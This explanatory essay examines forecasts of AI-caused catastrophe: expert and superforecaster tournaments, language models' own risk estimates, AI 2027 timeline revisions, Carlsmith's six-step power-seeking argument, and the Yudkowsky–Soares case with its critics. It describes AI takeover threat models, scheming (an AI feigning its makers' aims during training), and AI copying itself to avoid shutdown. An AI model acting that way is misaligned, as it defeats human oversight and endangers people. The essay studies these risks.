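These experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

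The panel considered smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. The institute calls such an event "smaller-scale", though $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic in the University of Queensland's survey. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure as causes. Superforecasters evidently expect serious harm from AI but doubt that it will kill more than 800 million people.

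### Asking AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts such questions to AI as well. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute picks the models that score highest on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median.

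The first results put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts had answered a similar question a few months earlier, and their figure for 2050 was 2%, a third of the models' figure. The models' 6% is the median of four forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two forecasts therefore average 6%, and since neither is above 7.5%, three of the four models gave at least 4.5%.

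A much larger exercise followed in November. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the basic extinction question from AI Impacts' survey, word for word. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

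The 10% and the dashboard's 6% are answers to different questions. Kauk asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline, while the institute asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

The language models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the problem separately would be, because the models learn from much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk. Kauk considers their answers unlikely to be independent judgements. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasts in 18% of their explanations. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their best estimate, as one would expect if they were mostly recalling a familiar range.

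Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* forecasters is worth only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 241 models are worth about 1.25 independent forecasters. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors on a question whose answer is unknown.

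Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating published figures from their training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for cheap models to 13% for expensive ones. The more capable models may be better at assessing the danger, or their developers may have trained them on different text. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave the published figures out.

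The dashboard's models deserve more attention, because the best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. But these were short-range questions, and the dashboard's models can find the human panels' figures when they search the web, so their agreement or disagreement with those figures is not a fully independent check.

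Two further weaknesses matter for AI risk. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Estimates of how risk would change under a new policy or with faster progress are conditional. He also writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous hard problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published what appears to be a solution to one.

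### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
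|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 2.3% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. All four results depended on how fast AI systems improved, so the table is better read as one large surprise than as four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence for them.

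Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate every technology. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The comparison favors the rules somewhat, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, the result is discouraging for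 anyone who wants to rely on such forecasters for AI catastrophe, where there is no trend to continue.

The underestimates continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to eighteen.

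In August 2025 Todd joined the institute's expert panel. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. But it had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

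Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so these results support his view, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. His conclusion still fits the tournament's results and the experience of other specialists. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

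Todd also credits most forecasters with expecting AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and he agrees that there has been no large one. People who underestimated AI's test scores were not necessarily wrong about how quickly those abilities would change the world.

### The moving dates of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published forecasts that are more detailed than most. It is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought this as likely as not, had already moved to 2028 when the scenario was published. The scenario kept the earlier date because 2027 was still his mode, the year he thought most likely,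 and because changing it would have been inconvenient.

In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that the project had pushed back its predictions. The project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that the newspapers had compared its old mode (the single most likely date) with its new medians, which made the delay look longer. The predictions had still moved later, and Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding, an early step in the scenario, was by then late 2029. During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

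| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

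In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding than they had expected. A single date can hide how uncertain a forecaster is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's median forecast in August was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

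The last row describes a harder milestone than the others, so the November revision was larger than the dates suggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based the revision mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely thanks to AI. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that a probability below 4%, and they admit they have no firm explanation for the model's failure. The new forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

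The AI 2027 scenario has done fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the project put it at 70% to 90%. The authors graded their own predictions, but few other forecasters made predictions specific enough to grade. The results are some evidence that they understand how AI develops, but the part of the scenario in which humanity loses control has not yet been tested.

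### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasts of how AI will do in mathematics competitions and coding tests are relevant mainly to the chance that very powerful AI arrives. Nobody has a track record of forecasting whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

The panels also estimated the risk on the assumption of rapid progress. Even if the forecasters' repeated underestimates meant that rapid progress was certain, the 2026 panel's figures would put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 5% instead of 2%. When the superforecasters of 2022 were told to assume that AI would be able to replace all human labour by 2070, they still gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance. Correcting their mistake about capability should raise their estimates of risk, perhaps severalfold, but not to the concerned group's 20%. To justify a larger increase, someone would have to show that the superforecasters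 were also wrong about what powerful AI would do, or about how people would respond to it.

The same reasoning applies to those who expect the worst. Someone who in 2022 predicted AI's olympiad gold deserves more trust about next year's models, but several of the people best placed to forecast AI capabilities are company leaders who think the future will probably go well. If skill at predicting AI progress were enough to judge the risk of catastrophe, people with that skill should agree about the risk more than they do.

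In the most direct test so far, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This evidence is limited, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the test could have missed a modest relationship. But neither side can use it to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

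More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but those about catastrophe itself will provide almost no evidence about which group forecast better. Superforecasters gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by then a 0.01% chance and experts gave it 0.35%, so if none happens, that outcome will have been only about 1.003 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. The 2023 crux about AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown should be more informative, because both groups said beforehand which answer would change their minds.

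## How an argument is turned into a probability

Forecasters with no past cases and no relevant track record can still reason their way to a probability. They usually list what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the estimates. The result depends heavily on how they divide up the possible futures and how they account for possibilities nobody listed.

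### Six steps to 5%

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems outside human control would permanently take power from humanity. His argument has six steps, and the probability he gives each step after the first assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

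1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that makes plans with a realistic grasp of what power is good for (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use (40%).
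4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. On step 3, he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thought ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. He also thought fear of lawsuits and public anger would make companies careful. On step 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control.

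*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the steps do not have to be independent to be multiplied in this way, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. It also warns against forgetting catastrophes that happen by other routes. Forecasters have to add the probability of these to the product unless they are prepared to say it is zero. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that did not fit his six steps. He did not try to estimate the risk from people misusing AI, so his 5% was not a complete p(doom).

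In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the six steps, but a change to one of them could have produced the increase. If step 5 goes from 40% to 80% and the other five stay the same, the product doubles.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, small changes at every step have a large effect on the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 70% give 12%, and six at 50% give less than 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures he considered defensible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

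A more recent example is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, whose author worked through eleven claims and arrived at 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high and made several corrections for bias and for factors the model had missed, which lowered the estimate to 3.38%. The corrections cut the original answer by a factor of eleven, so they mattered at least as much as the argument itself. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. It is hard to justify two decimal places for an estimate that can change fivefold in a year.

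### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made the chance of nomination about 2%. Yudkowsky revisited this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's figures Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination.

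Yudkowsky thinks splitting an argument into many steps usually misleads people, because they fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early steps had happened. Silver probably judged the later stages from how things looked in August, when it was hard to picture Trump having already won four contests. People also treat steps as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. They are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by adding more steps.

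The first of these mistakes can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to turn out to be a treacherous technology or a manageable one. If it is treacherous, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is manageable, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> = 27%.

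The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence that the technology is treacherous. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82% chance, and once the second has happened, the third has an 89% chance. A forecaster who kept answering "about 50%" would think she was being cautious, but her estimates for the second and third steps would be too low.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

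Carlsmith had anticipated this and included a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. But he was already used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that using six steps didn't distort his estimate.

Other people's answers do change with the format. Soares gave the steps of the three-step version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. His quick figures for the six-step version multiplied to 69%, although he knew about the bias and had predicted that it would affect him. Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report, put the overall risk at 65%, but his six probabilities multiply to 44%.

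These gaps show that people give higher answers when asked directly, but not that those answers are better. Carlsmith pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things it depends on, and that some outcomes do require a long series of events. Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance of reviving people whose bodies are frozen after death, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were properly conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems right. Silver's forecast illustrates well how the method can go wrong, but one election cannot show how often it does.

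### Whether doom or safety needs more to go right

Carlsmith also reversed his argument to estimate humanity's chance of avoiding this catastrophe, which came to about 95%. Soares objected that this was the same calculation, since humanity still escaped if any one of the steps failed. He thinks that catastrophe can come about in many ways and that avoiding it requires many things to go right.

To illustrate this form of argument, Soares supposed that humanity would survive to 2070 only if it had at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem was fairly easy (75%), and the research culture was competent and safety-minded (60%). Each probability sounds moderate or even hopeful, but their product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares chose these numbers to show that the side with the longer list of requirements tends to lose, not as his own estimates.

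Carlsmith replied that safety does not strictly need all three requirements. A mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem, and humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning. If humanity still had a 50% chance of surviving when one or more of the requirements was missing, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, rather than 22.5%.

Carlsmith's steps are not all necessary for a catastrophe either, because a laboratory could release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith thinks such cases account for well under half of the risk. Soares thinks they add more, but most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from the probabilities they gave to the steps.

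Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, made a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position from which they can hardly lose. For AI, that would be a lasting state in which nobody releases a system that could disempower humanity. He thought readers who work through Carlsmith's steps tend to picture one system or one group of systems, and so forget how many developers would have to be careful. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 64%. Lifland's own figures for the six steps multiply to 30%.

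Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important, but he thought that aiming for a good future in general would raise too many other questions, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

Lists of routes to catastrophe can mislead as badly as lists of steps. Six independent routes at 50% each would make catastrophe 98% likely, whereas six required steps at 50% each would make it 1.6% likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly overestimating each of many routes produces a very high total. It adds that people seldom do this calculation, and instead just call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to assume that the total must be large.

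A sensible model usually needs to combine steps that must all happen with failures that are each enough to cause doom. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probability that transformative AI arrives by the probability that it then takes over. In its formula, doom follows a takeover unless the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. With a 50% chance of failure at each of these two points, doom would follow 75% of takeovers.

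Forecasters also have to decide what to assume about futures that fit none of their categories. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that debates about AI risk normally start by assuming that humanity survives and ask how it might not. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead starts by assuming that AI destroys humanity and looks for ways out. It considers four: technical barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans research into such AI, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The probability of doom is the probability that all four fail.

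If each way out has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, this method gives doom a probability of 6%. At 90% each, the probability is 66%. Moderate estimates therefore produce a low figure, as they do with Carlsmith's steps. But Carlsmith's product counts futures nobody described as survival, while Cappelen and colleagues count them as doom.

Suppose a forecaster can describe routes to doom with a total probability of 5% and routes to survival with a total of 60%. The other 35% covers futures she has not imagined. With the same beliefs, she would report a 5% risk if she treated survival as the default and a 40% risk if she treated doom as the default. To avoid this, she could estimate how likely the unimagined futures are to end in doom, but her argument gives her no basis for that estimate. For a technology as unfamiliar as superintelligence, the unimagined futures may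 account for the largest part of the final probability.

### Averaging answers that are far apart

Even when people agree on the steps, the choice of average used to combine their probabilities can change the result severalfold. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Alex Bates, whose background was in health economics, entered an essay called *Dissolving AI Risk*. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for steps similar to Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline. He then mixed their answers to produce a large set of artificial forecasts.

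Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds in those forecasts. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, was 9.65%. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to cause a major change in its plans, so the choice of average determined whether his result looked radical or fairly normal.

A simple case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose two estimates of the risk, 0.1% and 30%, deserve equal weight. Their arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 30%) / 2, or about 15%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 1/999 and 3/7. Multiply these and take the square root:

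√(1/999 × 3/7) = 0.0207.

Converted back to a probability, 0.0207 / 1.0207 is about 2%.

The arithmetic mean barely depends on how small the lower estimate is. If that estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 15%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 2% to less than 0.07%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, provided nobody answered 100%. Bates therefore changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, reasoning that nobody could really have meant the original answers.

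The arithmetic mean is the right one for a person who has to act without knowing which of two risk levels is correct. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 1 black ball in every thousand and the other with 300, and then draws a ball. Over 2,000 such draws, about 301 balls would be black, or 15%. Someone offering bets on black at the odds implied by a 2% chance would quickly lose money.

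The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining several people's forecasts of the same event. It takes account of the important difference between 0.1% and 1%, and it stops one very high answer from dominating a group of low ones, though one extremely low answer can dominate instead. There are respectable theoretical arguments for using it, and some evidence that it makes pooled forecasts more accurate.

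Bates's critics accepted much of this. One of them, who worked at FTX's foundation, was willing to pool experts' estimates with a geometric mean. He objected to using it again at the end, when the fund had to decide how to spend its money given a range of possible risk levels. That decision calls for an arithmetic mean, as in the example of the two urns.

Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the whole distribution mattered more than any average. His main conclusion was that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This may be true, but our overall risk could still be well above 3%. If one house in ten is going to burn down and nobody knows which, each resident probably lives in a house that won't burn but still faces a 10% chance of a fire.

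The critic added that the same overall risk can be divided into "worlds" in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a nine-in-ten chance of a 0.1% risk and a one-in-ten chance of a 99.1% risk. Bates's distribution would be most useful if researchers could find out which kind of world we are in, and he recommended spending more on that research. Without it, a fund choosing how much to spend on AI safety should use the 9.65% figure from his survey.

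### Finding the step that people disagree about

Splitting an argument into steps is more useful for comparing people's views than for producing a trustworthy total. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate Carlsmith's six probabilities, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column of the table gives Soares's quick figures for the same steps.

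| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
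| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters' final estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, even though they were more pessimistic than he was on each of the first three steps, which include whether powerful AI is coming and whether it would be hard to make safe. They gave those steps a combined chance of 42%, twice his 21%. Their final estimate was lower because they disagreed with him about what happens after people start using dangerous systems. Carlsmith gave the last three steps a combined chance of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 0.5%.

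The total is less reliable. When asked directly for the probability of the whole sequence, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. The multiple stage effect may explain the gap, but so may the table's use of the group's median for each step, because multiplying those medians does not generally give the median of each forecaster's own product.

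Step 5 accounts for the largest part of the gap. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 40% for that step alone, their overall probability would rise eightfold, to 1.7%. More evidence that alignment is hard would make much less difference, since even certainty about step 3 would not quite double their overall probability. Arguments about whether people could contain an AI system that had already done enormous damage could therefore change their forecast more. Soares thinks Carlsmith's own estimate for step 5 is too low. He thinks an AI able to do $1 trillion in damage would probably be able to disempower humanity, and he expects governments to waste any warning, as he thinks they did after COVID-19.

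The method also works for estimates that look too extreme to discuss. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, more than three million times lower than Soares's estimate. His figure is that low mainly because he gave 0.1% for step 3 and 0.5% for step 5. His other four probabilities multiply to about 4%, so changing his mind about when powerful AI will arrive would raise his estimate relatively little.

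The superforecasters' written arguments did not move Carlsmith much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on such a long-range question. He conceded that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations, which is hard to argue about in writing. He was even less inclined to defer to them on step 6, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because he considers that largely a question of ethics. Someone who thinks AI might do something worthwhile with the future could give this step a low probability, while someone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe by definition would give it 100%. Setting it to 100% would raise the superforecasters' overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing what they expect to happen.

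## The case for near-certain catastrophe and the replies to it

The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's steps put the risk at 1% or lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite extreme through their own chain of reasoning. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, no matter who made it. They give no percentage, but they seem to put the probability well above 90%. Their claim applies only if someone builds such a system, and they want governments to prevent that.

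Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, make a shorter version of the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Yudkowsky and Soares among the co-authors. They would not rule out AI that surpasses every human within a year or two, and they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The argument in the book has five main steps:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses what goes on inside.
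2. Training a system to behave well does not fix its aims.
3. Most of the aims it could end up with leave no place for humans.
4. A superintelligence with such aims would win a conflict with humanity.
5. There is no second try, because the first failure on that scale kills everyone.

If the five steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 98%, given the earlier ones, for the combined probability to pass 90%. If any one step had a probability of 80%, the combined probability could not exceed 80%. Yudkowsky would answer that people who go step by step tend to set each figure too low, which is the multiple stage fallacy. That is a good reason to choose the figures carefully, but it doesn't change how high they must be for the total to pass 90%.

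### What developers know about the systems they train

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that developers train these systems instead of designing them. Engineers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI rather than crafting one. Researchers can work out what some of the numbers do, but they cannot yet determine a system's aims from them.

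The case for near certainty requires this ignorance to last until someone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it will be built with present methods, which makes this step true almost by definition. But their conclusion then applies only to futures in which methods have barely improved. If researchers learned to read a system's aims before systems became dangerous, somebody could build a superintelligence without everyone dying, and the argument wouldn't rule that out.

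### Whether training fixes a system's aims

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second step with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Once people understood enough chemistry, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They also invented contraception. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the selection pressure alone, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are in an equally poor position to predict what a superintelligence will want.

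Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep working towards a result when it meets obstacles, and from the outside that looks the same as having a goal.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the evolutionary comparison fails. Evolution shaped the genes that build a brain, but it never adjusted what an individual brain learned. Training adjusts the AI's network directly, using examples that developers choose, and developers can test the result and train it again. If he is right, the sucralose example is poor evidence about AI, and evidence about whether training succeeds has to come from AI systems themselves.

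An AI's aims will almost certainly be slightly wrong, because no training method is perfect. But the claim that extinction is nearly certain requires a much stronger premise, that no combination of training, testing and monitoring will get the aims close enough for humans to survive. How close they need to be depends on the alternatives.

### Counting possible aims

A superintelligence could have many different aims, and very few of them involve people living well. More energy and raw material would help with almost any of the others, and humans use both. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect people to die as a side effect of a superintelligence taking those resources.

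This reasoning resembles a counting argument, in which an outcome is likely because most possibilities lead to it. Nora Belrose and Pope attacked such arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly targeted a version about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, AI could not learn anything.

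Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photographs as cats or dogs and is then given 100 new ones. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones. Fewer than one in 10<sup>16</sup> of these labellings gets at least 90 of the new photographs right, so a network that picked one at random would almost certainly do worse. Trained networks often do this well because training does not pick at random from everything that fits the data.

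Belrose and Pope are right that simply counting possibilities shows nothing. Evan Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. He counts the programs a network could implement and gives simpler ones more weight, which correctly predicts that networks generalise well. The question is then whether training produces harmful aims more easily than harmless ones. A network that generalises perfectly may still have learned "get a high score" instead of "do what the developers want", since both fit nearly all the same examples.

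Belrose and Pope then put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is as bold as the claim they were attacking. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a probability that low needs positive evidence that training reliably avoids it.

Even a superintelligence with bad aims might not kill everyone. Paul Christiano has argued that one with even a slight concern for humans might spare them, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. The survivors could still have lost power for good, which would be an existential catastrophe. Anyone nearly certain that everyone will die therefore has to assume that training leaves no trace of such concern, an assumption that isn't needed to be nearly certain of disempowerment.

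### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict the result of this conflict without knowing how it would go, just as an amateur chess player can expect to lose to a top program without foreseeing its moves. Bensinger and colleagues stress that AI stayed at human level in Go only briefly. Within a year it went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

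But Go has fixed rules, and both players start with the same resources. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability (what a system can do) from power (what it is in a position to change). They expect people to control how much power AI gets with fairly ordinary tools, such as narrow permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to rebuild them around the new motors.

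Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction. They doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The near-tie between professional forecasters and the best bots in summer 2026 is consistent with their doubt about forecasting, though the bots would contradict it if they improved much further. The small effect of AI on output and employment so far also fits their view.

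Slow adoption by the wider economy would give less protection if the danger began inside an AI company. Developers use their own models first, often giving them broad access to computers and code, and don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. The case for human control then depends on whether a few companies under heavy competitive pressure take the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

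David Thorstad has questioned whether AI could pull so far ahead at all. His target in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the idea that AI which improves itself will set off runaway growth in intelligence. He thinks such an extraordinary rate of growth needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect less. Ideas get harder to find, for example. Keeping computer chips on their historical path of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

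1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*).

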